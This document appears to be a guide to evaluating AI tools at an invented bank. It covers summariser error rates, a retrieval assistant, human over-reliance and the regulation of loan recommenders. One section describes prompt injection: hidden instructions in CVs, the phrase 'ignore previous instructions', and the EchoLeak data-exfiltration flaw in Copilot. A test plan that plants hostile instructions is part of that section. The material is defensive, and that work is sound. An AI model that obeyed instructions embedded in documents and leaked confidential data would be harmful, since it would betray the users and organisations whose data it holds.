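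A tired reader could miss some of these errors. Two of the products recorded what patients had said on the phone as findings from a physical examination. Another note listed a heart test as done when the patient still had to arrange it. The products were tested without access to patient records, which might prevent some invented names and dates in real use. With those two types of error excluded, 24.8% of notes still had a failure.

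The 31.3% depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions, which were to reject a candidate error if they could defend doing so. On a sample of 115 notes, the full panel found errors in 27.8%. The researchers then told one of the same models to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, and it found errors in 96.5%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, gives a range of published hallucination rates for medical summaries from 1.47% (Asgari and colleagues) to 61.6%. Differences in what researchers count could explain much of that range.

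The bank can't use any of these numbers as its own. But they show why it has to finish the error guide before anyone counts errors, since a team that can change the guide afterwards can produce almost any error rate it wants.

### When an automated grader can replace people

An AI grader could read all 300 summaries in minutes, but it would probably be poor at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues tested AI graders on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair differed by one planted error, and the test was whether the grader scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Eight grader designs were right 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. In real use a grader has no clean copy for comparison, and without one, none of the eight could reliably tell notes with omissions from complete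 ones.

The researchers' explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one, as the bank's human graders do. Listing facts first had made GPT-4 worse at writing notes, so the method seems to suit checking better than drafting. The best single prompt of this kind flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The eight original designs ran without extended reasoning, to match the budget of everyday checking, and a more expensive grader may do better.

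The bank could use an automated grader instead of people to check for invented content and distortions once the grader has caught 59 out of 59 representative errors that people found in the bank's own summaries. The test needs the bank's own errors because the thresholds that Fox and colleagues set using planted errors did not carry over to notes from real products. People should keep checking for omissions until the grader passes the same test for them.

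For the first release, automating the grading would save at most about 50 hours. An automated grader becomes more useful later, when the vendor updates the model and the team wants to check thousands of summaries for a sudden change.

### Three serious errors in 300 summaries

Suppose the graders find three serious errors in the 300 summaries. The observed rate is 1%, which is the bank's limit, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. At that rate the summariser would make about 6,200 serious errors a year, instead of the 2,400 the bank tolerates.

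A generous limit is reasonable because readers attended the meeting and can open the transcript, but the bank already allowed for this when it chose 1%. Accepting 2.6% for the same reason would count the safeguard twice. Nobody has measured how many errors attendees catch, either. If they caught a third, about the doctors' best rate, more than 4,000 errors a year could get through. Attendees may do better because they remember the meeting. The bank could test this by giving volunteers summaries with planted errors.

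Linking each sentence of the summary to the matching part of the transcript would make invented content and distortions easier to catch. It would do less to reveal omitted decisions, because the summary has no sentence that links to them.

A better argument for a higher limit is that staff make mistakes in their own notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per clinical note written by a person. If the bank graded its employees' minutes with the same guide and found serious errors in 5% of them, a summariser at 2.6% would be an improvement. The bank could then raise the limit for the next test, but raising it now to turn a failed test into a pass would make the limit meaningless.

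So the result doesn't justify a full release, but it's good enough for a limited trial. If a quarter of the staff used the summariser for three months, they would produce about 15,000 summaries, probably with fewer than 400 serious errors. Meanwhile, the team could look for the cause of the three errors and test a corrected version on new meetings.

The new test should be large enough to allow a few failures. A test of 773 summaries that allows up to three serious errors supports the same 1% limit. A summariser with a true error rate of 0.3% would pass it about 80% of the time, compared with 41% for the minimum test of 299. The larger test takes about 130 hours of grading. The decision might read:

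> We are not yet releasing the summariser to all staff. We found three serious errors in 300 summaries, so the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, and our limit is 1%. For three months, a quarter of staff may use it for meetings they attended, with the transcript attached. The head of office technology owns it and will switch it off if it shows anyone a meeting they did not attend. We will decide on full release after testing a corrected version on 773 new meetings, where we will allow at most three serious errors.

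### News alerts that nobody checks

Tier 1 suits the summariser because of who reads the summaries and what they do with them, so similar software with different readers or uses can belong in a much higher tier.

In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps. One summary had falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the summaries looked as if they came from the news organisations' own apps. The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. It announced the suspension after more criticism, but kept the summaries for other apps and put them in italics.

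The biggest difference from the bank's case is that most people who see a news alert know nothing about the event, whereas the bank's readers were at the meeting. Readers of the alert could open the article with one tap, but the alert carried the BBC's name and gave them no reason to doubt it. Labelling the summaries as AI-written would not have shown readers which ones were false.

The errors also harmed people and organisations that weren't using the feature, including the subjects of the stories and the BBC. Non-users therefore need a way to report errors too, since a button that only users can see doesn't help someone a summary has defamed. The owner also has to be able to act in less than a month.

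By the bank's criteria, this kind of news summariser belongs in Tier 4, because a false alert can seriously harm someone and nobody decides whether to send it. The bank would face a similar problem if it condensed letters about loan terms into phone alerts. A customer might read "no payment due" and never open the letter, which says that this applies only to the first month.

### Summaries in a patient's record

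Medical scribes are harder to classify. The clinician who reviews a note was present at the consultation, just as the bank's reader was present at the meeting. But the next person to read it, months later, may be a doctor who wasn't there and may have no recording to check. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin although the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. A doctor who trusted that note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

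Official UK policy on scribes has changed twice since April 2025. That month, NHS England issued guidance that treated scribes as medical devices if they summarised as well as transcribed, according to PharmiWeb. By October 2025, suppliers had to register in Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, to join a national registry, according to the NHS's *Latest news* page. The current guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, dates from 29 July 2026. Under it, a scribe is not a medical device if its only purpose is to summarise a consultation for a clinician to review.

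The same scribe becomes a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves the record and orders tests without a clinician's review. Identical software also becomes one if the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects to this reliance on the manufacturer's stated purpose. It also argues that a summary already involves clinical judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include.

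The MHRA may well be right on the legal question of intended purpose, but the College has the better argument about risk, since a missing allergy is equally dangerous however the product is advertised. A bank should be careful not to assume that a tool outside the regulations is low-risk. Under the bank's own criteria, a medical scribe would be in Tier 3 because a wrong note could seriously harm a patient.

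Even when a scribe is unregulated, NHS England's guidance tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, write a safety case, assess data protection and audit the notes. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the regulator, adds that users must review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for patient care.

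That makes the clinician's review the main safeguard, and there is little evidence yet on how well it works in hospitals. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an inquiry and expects to report in summer 2027. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports its initial findings that hospitals are adopting scribes faster while the safety implications remain unclear, and that the routes for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks.

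## Testing an internal assistant

The bank's staff assistant also depends on a person to catch its mistakes, but that person is usually asking because they don't know the answer. The assistant is in Tier 2, so the team needs everything it needed for the summariser, plus evidence that the assistant finds the right documents, doesn't reveal confidential ones, and gives no answer when the documents don't contain one.

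### From question to answer

Most assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a library of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a typical system and traced its errors to four stages. The examples in the table are from the invented bank.

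| Stage | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Software cuts each document into short passages and indexes them by meaning | One passage says "Branch staff may waive this fee" and the next says "except on business accounts" |
| Retrieval | The software picks out the passages most similar to the question | A clerk asks about a "bounced payment", but the policy calls it a "returned item" |
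| Reranking | A second model sorts those passages by relevance and passes on the best few | The right passage comes ninth, and only eight go through |
| Answering | A language model writes an answer from the passages it receives | The model applies the limit for card fees to an overdraft fee |

The researchers examined 377 wrong answers by hand and traced each to the earliest stage that failed. They attributed 161 to retrieval, 77 to splitting and 46 to reranking. The other 93, about a quarter, began at the answering stage. A better language model might detect missing information more often, but it can't quote a rule that the search didn't find. The bank's team should therefore save the passages the model was given for each wrong answer, or it may spend weeks rewording the model's instructions when the fault is in the search.

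Leung and colleagues then changed how their system split documents and let more passages through. The share of correct answers rose from 73% to 83% on about 3,100 questions. But the number of answers with invented content also rose, from 34 to 53, so a team that repairs the search has to test the answers again. Both counts are rough because they came from an automated classifier, which agreed with people about which stage was at fault only 58% of the time.

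The study left out faults in the documents themselves, which could be a bank's biggest problem. *EvidenT* (2026) describes company repositories as fragmented and inconsistent. If the library still holds last year's fee schedule, the assistant can quote it accurately and give the wrong fee. The test should include questions whose answers changed recently.

Links to sources help less than they appear to. *EvidenT* also describes "citation drift", in which a model cites the right document for a claim that the document doesn't support. According to *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026), standard systems never check whether the passages support the answer. A clerk can reasonably feel reassured by a link to the correct policy, so the graders need to open the link and read the passage.

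Some newer assistants search in several steps. The one in *AgenticRAG* (2026) can search, look for a phrase within a document and open the document to read more. This should reduce the damage when a document is split between a rule and its exception, since the model can read on to the exception. But an assistant that opens more documents also has more chances to read something harmful.

### Why internal does not mean low-risk

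Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, retrieves only documents that the user could normally open. That is the right design, but it works only if the permissions are set correctly. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which evaluated a trial across the UK government, warns that the search may show users files they should never have had access to.

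A manager at the bank might save a list of planned redundancies in a folder open to all staff, where it goes unnoticed because nobody knows what it is called. If an employee later asks the assistant, "Are there any plans for my branch?", it could return the list in seconds. This would be a serious leak even though the assistant worked as designed.

Staff also act on the assistant's answers and repeat them to customers, so one outdated passage can mislead everyone who asks about the same fee. If each of the 5,000 staff asks 100 questions a year, the assistant gives 500,000 answers, and the summariser's limit of 1% would allow 5,000 serious errors. If the bank halves the limit to 0.5%, or 2,500 serious errors a year, then by the earlier formula the assistant must answer 598 test questions without a serious error. Grading those answers would take about 100 hours at ten minutes each.

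### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. The developer might write "Answer the question from the passages below". The software then adds the employee's question and the passages, and the model predicts the text that follows. If a passage contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it.

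In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve it for interview. The applicant never has access to the system. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, so there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

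An internal library contains a lot of text from outsiders, including complaints, CVs, suppliers' contracts and emails. Filtering out phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" won't stop attacks, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, but not impossible. David C puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what the model can do if an attack succeeds, and endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

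Taken literally, the rule would stop the assistant from comparing a customer's complaint with the bank's internal fee policy, since the customer can't read the policy. Such comparisons are a large part of what clerks would want the assistant for. The bank could instead apply a weaker version that stops the assistant from opening staff records or board papers in any conversation that includes outside text.

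A hidden instruction can do serious harm even if the assistant can only read. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that became public in June 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could get Copilot to send out sensitive information without the user doing anything. GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classes the flaw as information disclosure through injected commands. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft had already fixed it and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

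The attack only needed Copilot to have access to confidential material, be open to influence from an attacker's text, and have a route to the outside network. Copilot didn't have to pay anyone or delete anything. A useful assistant can't easily be built without the access and the openness to influence, but the bank can block the route out by preventing the assistant and its answers from contacting any outside address. Engineers can test that block directly, much as they would test a payment limit.

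### A test matrix for the bank

The numbers below are illustrations.

| What the bank tests | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 50 questions about planted confidential documents from each of six accounts: a teller, a branch manager, an HR officer, an IT administrator, a contractor and a former employee | No passage that the account may not open reaches the model |
| Accuracy | 598 real questions from staff, covering every main topic | No serious errors |
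| Citations | The same 598 questions | The cited passage supports at least 95% of the answers given |
| Refusal | 59 questions, after the team removes the documents that answer them | The assistant reports every time that it found no answer |
| Needless refusal | The same 598 questions | The assistant declines to answer at most 5% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 documents with planted instructions, covering every type of document that outsiders can write | None exposes a forbidden file or sends data outside the bank, and the team investigates every altered answer |
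| Logs | 20 answers chosen at random | A colleague outside the team can identify the user, the passages and the document versions behind each one |

The access test checks the passages that reach the model because an answer may omit a secret by chance. Each planted document should contain an invented fact, such as the closing date of a branch that doesn't exist, so that nobody can mistake a leak for a guess. The testers should also withdraw an account's permission and repeat the question, since the search index may still hold the old permissions. A single leak should stop the release, because a faulty permission will fail in the same way every time.

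Leung and colleagues give a good example of what to look for in the refusal test. Someone asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018, and the system replied that it had raised none, when the documents contained nothing about it. At the bank, a clerk might ask whether there is a fee for closing a dead customer's account, get a confident "no", and pass it on to the family.

The researchers' classifier put only 6 of 832 errors in this category, but that count is too low. Several of their examples from other categories are also questions that the system should have declined, such as one about which stock exchange a company trades on. They filed these under the earlier stage that caused the mistake.

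If the answer is in a document that the employee isn't allowed to open, the assistant should respond as if the document didn't exist, because a reply such as "You don't have access to the redundancy plan" reveals that there is one.

David C recommends logs detailed enough to reveal suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually need several attempts, so failed requests can give an early warning. The logs will contain confidential passages, so the bank needs to restrict who can read them. Some products may fail the log test. In the UK trial, participants who built their own Copilot agents on a folder of files found that the agents struggled to identify which documents an answer came from.

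### Whether staff catch the errors

Recent experiments give little support for relying on staff to check what an internal assistant tells them, although this is the usual defence of such assistants.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants saw each figure next to the table, with the rules for judging it on the same screen. They corrected 82% of errors such as mistyped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply one of the rules to see the mistake, they corrected only 31%.

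Only four of the scored tables contained errors, so one hard table may have strongly affected the 31% figure. Still, the bank should worry most about misapplied rules, and its clerks won't have the policy open beside the answer. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, gave participants reasoning questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and let some of them choose whether to consult a chatbot (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The participants didn't know that the researchers had programmed the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

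In the first study, people who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right, 46% without a chatbot and 31% when it was wrong. The fall from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm than the 80%, because people without a chatbot got more than half of the answers wrong anyway. Across all the experiments, the 1,372 participants overruled faulty answers 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

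People may also stop admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Of the participants without AI, 44% were willing to admit ignorance, compared with 3% of those with it. Payment raised the second figure to only 8%. At the bank, this could mean that fewer clerks ask an experienced colleague.

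Other results are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification before they saw the AI's advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may protect people, although the different task may also explain the result. Answering first would do little for an employee who has no initial answer.

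Many of these participants were also unfamiliar with the task and had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four, all of which involved specialists on tasks that suited their expertise. The bank can therefore reasonably expect more from its fraud investigators than from online volunteers. But the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients were also specialists, and they missed most of the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so the bank has to measure it among its own staff.

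### Measuring detection at the bank

The bank can run an exercise in a copy of the assistant, where nobody will act on a wrong answer. For example, 100 employees from different departments could each work through 20 realistic questions and decide whether to use the assistant's answer, correct it or ask someone. Four of the 20 answers would be wrong: one gives an incorrect amount, one relies on an outdated policy, one leaves out an exception, and one cites a document that doesn't support it. The bank should tell staff that the exercise tests the assistant and that nobody will use the results to judge them.

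The bank then needs two figures, which Beck and colleagues call undercorrection and overcorrection:

undercorrection = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

overcorrection = right answers rejected / all right answers

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains why a test of whether people catch errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. An employee who rejected everything would catch every error but would get no use from the assistant.

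Suppose staff accept 160 of the 400 wrong answers and reject 160 of the 1,600 right ones. Undercorrection is 40% and overcorrection is 10%. At those rates, if the assistant makes 2,500 serious errors a year, staff would miss about 1,000 of them and reject nearly 50,000 right answers. The true number of missed errors is probably higher, because people pay less attention when errors are rare, and perhaps one answer in 200 is wrong in real use, compared with one in five in the exercise. The results for each type of error matter more than the average, since staff might catch nearly every odd-looking amount but almost no missing exceptions.

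After release, the logs are an easier way to measure how often employees check the assistant's answers. If employees open the source for only 8% of answers, they can have properly checked very few of the rest, except where they already knew the rule.

### What the UK's Copilot trials measured

A survey of users is much easier to run than any of these tests, and the results are usually favourable. In a trial in late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees for three months. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% didn't want to go back to working without it. The 7,115 respondents chose from ranges such as "more than an hour", and the evaluators calculated the average from the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

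The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a stronger design. It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who didn't have Copilot, adjusted for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But staff had volunteered or been nominated, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and every outcome was self-reported. The evaluation didn't include frontline staff, so it provides little evidence about clerks who deal with customers.

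These trials are reasonable evidence that many office workers feel the assistant saves them time, but they can't establish that its answers were right. In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 22% of the 300 people who kept diaries had noticed false or misleading information and 43% had not. The 43% may have received accurate answers or missed the errors, and some users told interviewers that they didn't check everything.

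The same department watched 11 employees do set tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. On a five-point scale, Copilot users' summaries of reports averaged 4 for accuracy, compared with 2.5 for non-users. The Copilot users' data analysis averaged 1.5, compared with 2.7 for non-users, and took over four minutes longer. Diary-keepers, however, had reported that Copilot saved them time on such work. Eleven people are too few to settle anything, but scored tasks can reveal mistakes that users don't notice.

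User surveys are even weaker evidence about security. The Government Digital Service published its findings on 2 June 2025, nine days before the public record of EchoLeak appeared, and a satisfied user would have had no way of noticing that flaw.

### Uses that need a higher tier

The assistant belongs in Tier 2 while it answers general questions about the bank's rules and the bank can correct the mistakes that follow. It needs Tier 3 evidence when its answers help to decide what happens to a particular person and a mistake could seriously harm them. For example, explaining the absence policy is a Tier 2 use, but advising whether an employee's absences justify a final warning, which applicant to interview, or whether a customer in financial difficulty qualifies for a payment holiday is a Tier 3 use. One HR participant in the UK trial worried about using Copilot for grievances and performance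 evaluations, where errors could damage the organisation's reputation.

The assistant would be in Tier 4 if its answers could cause serious harm and went straight to customers, or to another system that acts on them, without a person deciding whether to use them.

The bank can prohibit these uses in the context-of-use statement and have the assistant refer such questions to HR or a specialist team. Blocking questions that contain a name won't be enough, because a clerk can describe a case without one. Someone should read a random sample of, say, 200 questions a month and count those about a particular person's case. If managers regularly ask about warnings and dismissals, the bank should stop that use or assess it as a separate feature in Tier 3, starting with 2,995 test cases instead of 598.

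## Testing a regulated recommendation system for customers

The loan recommender advises customers about their own money, so everything it produces needs Tier 3 evidence. A serious error might be recommending a loan the customer can't afford, or leaving out a suitable loan that is clearly cheaper. The bank needs 2,995 test cases without a serious error. But passing this test won't be enough, because people outside the bank can also ask for evidence.

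A regulator may ask, two years after the recommender's release and after the people who built it have left, why the bank thought it was fit for use. The bank's records have to make sense to someone who wasn't involved. They also have to cover each group of customers the system affects, since a low overall error rate can hide a high one among, say, people with irregular incomes. Error rates don't explain individual recommendations, so if a customer asks why they never saw the cheaper loan, the bank has to be able to reconstruct that recommendation and correct it if it was wrong.

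### How a loan system becomes high-risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a machine, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. Point 5(b) of the list covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores.

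The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for credit or services. A credit score is any representation of creditworthiness, such as a number, a ranking or a label. A language model that describes a customer as "comfortable" or "stretched" before it picks a loan may therefore be producing a credit score, even if the bank doesn't call it one.

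Small differences in purpose can change the classification. The table applies the draft to several systems a bank might build.

| What the system does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Estimates what a customer could repay and offers loans accordingly | High-risk |
| Chooses who sees an advertisement for a loan, with no part in judging who could repay it | Not high-risk: personalised marketing |
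| Sets an interest rate using a score from a separate system | Not high-risk: pricing alone |
| Scores the customer and sets the rate in one process | High-risk |
| Assesses customers for travel loans only | Not high-risk: not an essential service |
| Looks for forged payslips | Not high-risk: fraud detection |
| Watches existing borrowers for early signs of default, for the bank's own risk management | Not high-risk |
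| Helps a customer to fill in the application form | Not high-risk |

The bank's recommender reads income, debts and account history. If it uses them to judge what a customer could repay, it belongs in the first row. The draft treats tools that assess whether a product suits a customer as marketing, but only if the result plays no part in assessing creditworthiness. That gives the product team some grounds to argue that the recommender only does marketing, because another system makes the lending decision. But it is hard to judge whether a loan suits someone without asking whether they could repay it.

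The bank can test the team's argument by halving the income in a few hundred customer records, changing nothing else, and running the recommender again. If many customers then get smaller loans or none, the bank will struggle to argue that the system ignores ability to repay. A web page offering "a loan you can afford" would also undermine the marketing argument. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a written exclusion of high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes them.

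The bank also can't call the system low-risk just because a clerk approves every offer. The European Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Splitting the recommender into one tool that scores customers and another that picks loans wouldn't make it low-risk either, because the Commission would assess the two together, just as the bank assesses its refund agent from complaint to payment.

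The recommender should stay in Tier 3 even if the bank's lawyers conclude that it is only marketing. A customer who sees only expensive loans pays the same interest whatever the system's legal classification, and a travel loan can be as hard to repay as any other. Like a floor rule, the legal list can raise the tier but not lower it.

### The exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) of the Act allows a provider to exempt a listed system that poses little risk. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. That would be the bank, even though a vendor supplies the language model. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

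- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making a letter clearer.
- It detects patterns or inconsistencies in people's past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules.

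The draft interprets all four narrowly. A tool that copies figures from payslips into a table could qualify, but one that produces a specific recommendation about a case goes beyond preparation, which is enough to disqualify the loan recommender.

A claim to an exception would fail anyway, because a system listed in Annex III can't use any of the exceptions if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, preferences or likely behaviour. Simply grouping customers by age isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting which loan a customer could manage is. A tool that picks customers for an advertisement also profiles them, but it isn't high-risk unless its purpose appears in Annex III.

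Some of the Commission's examples rely heavily on human review. The draft exempts a tool that summarises an official's conversation with someone applying for public benefits, because the official was present and can check the summary. It also exempts summaries of medical reports, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A bank could argue similarly for summaries of loan interviews. But in the experiments on human checking, people missed many of the errors, and leaving a customer's second income out of a summary could decide the application. The bank should measure how often its staff catch such omissions before relying on the exemption.

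The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration, but the Parliament and the member states' governments kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. Keeping it was a good decision, because otherwise regulators would have no easy way to find the systems that providers had exempted.

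### Evidence duties under the Act

The table lists the main duties of a provider and gives an example of what the bank could produce for each.

| Duty | Possible evidence for the loan recommender |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Each way an offer could harm a customer, with a test or safeguard for it |
| Data governance | Where the loan records came from, which customers they leave out, and how the team looked for bias |
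| Technical documentation | A description of the design, tests and limits that an inspector could follow |
| Automatic logs | The inputs, model version and available loans behind each recommendation |
| Instructions for use | What the system is for, and its known weaknesses |
| Human oversight | Results showing that named staff can understand, override and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Test results, including cases with missing or false data |
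| Quality management | Written procedures for testing and approving changes |
| Conformity assessment | A signed conclusion that the system meets the requirements |

An organisation that uses a high-risk system is a deployer and has its own duties. AFME, a trade association for European financial markets, lists these as using the system correctly, overseeing and monitoring it, and in certain cases informing the people it affects. The bank is both provider and deployer, so it is responsible for both sets of duties.

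The deployer must also assess the recommender's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the assessment's results to the market surveillance authority.

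The Act is less demanding than this list suggests. For credit systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. An inspector may see the evidence only after a complaint. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate, so the limit of 50 serious errors a year is the bank's own. The bank's Tier 3 requirements are stricter than the Act on both points.

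### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

The bank has more time than the original Act allowed. The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up the necessary bodies.

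A system that meets the standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, shows that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A bank that builds a recommender now has no official standard for testing the system's accuracy or data.

The classification guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, three and a half months after its deadline, and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that adoption was due by the end of the year, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version won't bind the courts. The bank should record which draft it relied on and recheck its classification when the final text appears.

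The bank also has an incentive to release the recommender before the new date. Cooley explains that a system lawfully on the market before that date can stay there without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. But releasing the recommender in November 2027 and leaving it unchanged would be a poor plan if it is built on a language model, because vendors withdraw old models and the bank would soon have to replace the system's most important part.

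### The United States and the United Kingdom

The American guidance of April 2026 is much less demanding for banks, which will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It describes sound practices for developing, validating and monitoring models, and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC expects it to be most useful for models that support significant lines of business, so in effect the effort needed depends on how material a model is.

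The guidance leaves out generative AI and agents. It would cover the loan recommender if the bank chose loans with a conventional statistical scorecard, but it doesn't cover a language model doing the same job, which is odd because the language model is harder to validate.

In April the regulators promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they appear not to have done so by early December. Instead, the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced it, using the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) is aimed mostly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the technology. For example, a simple agent that can start payments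 could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

That principle matches the bank's tiers, but the framework also lets the degree of human oversight affect a system's risk classification. Neither the European draft nor the bank's own procedure does. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, but a sensible bank will still prepare for its examiner's likely questions. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now also have a list of questions, documents and risk tiers.

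None of this exempts a US lender from lending laws. It still can't discriminate unlawfully and must give applicants its reasons for refusing credit.

Since July 2023, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The rules apply whether a person, a scorecard or a language model chooses the loan. Even if a system tested well before release, the bank therefore still needs to check afterwards, for example, whether borrowers fell behind with payments, whether they understood the fees, and whether vulnerable customers did worse than others.

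### Does the method make sense?

Validation starts with the reason for expecting the method to work. A scorecard combines facts such as income, debts and missed payments, and lenders have long experience of how these relate to repayment. Explaining why a language model should work is much harder, because it was trained to predict text. It may have learned a lot about loans, but nobody can identify the part that weighs a customer's debts.

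The bank can at least look for signs that the model is responding to details that shouldn't matter. Testers can change details such as the customer's name, the format of a date or the order of the loans, and run each case again. Suppose reversing the order of the loans changes the recommendation in 8% of cases. At that rate, about 4,000 customers a year would get a recommendation that depended on the order of the loans.

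A safer design limits the language model to explaining recommendations made by ordinary software. The software can calculate the largest monthly payment a customer can afford, remove every loan with a higher payment, and sort the rest by total cost. The bank's lawyers should still treat the whole system as high-risk, but the validators would have a formula to examine.

### What past loans can and can't show

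The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If its staff used to refuse most self-employed applicants, the records contain few self-employed borrowers, and those few were probably unusually safe. A recommender could score very well on these records and still be wrong about self-employed customers after release. The validators should count the cases in each important group and report which groups have too few to support a conclusion.

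Repayment is also an imperfect measure of whether a loan was right for a customer. Some people repay an unaffordable loan by skipping other bills or borrowing from relatives, and the bank records these loans as successes. To find these cases, experienced lending staff can review a sample of repaid loans and judge from the customer's income and spending at the time whether each one was affordable.

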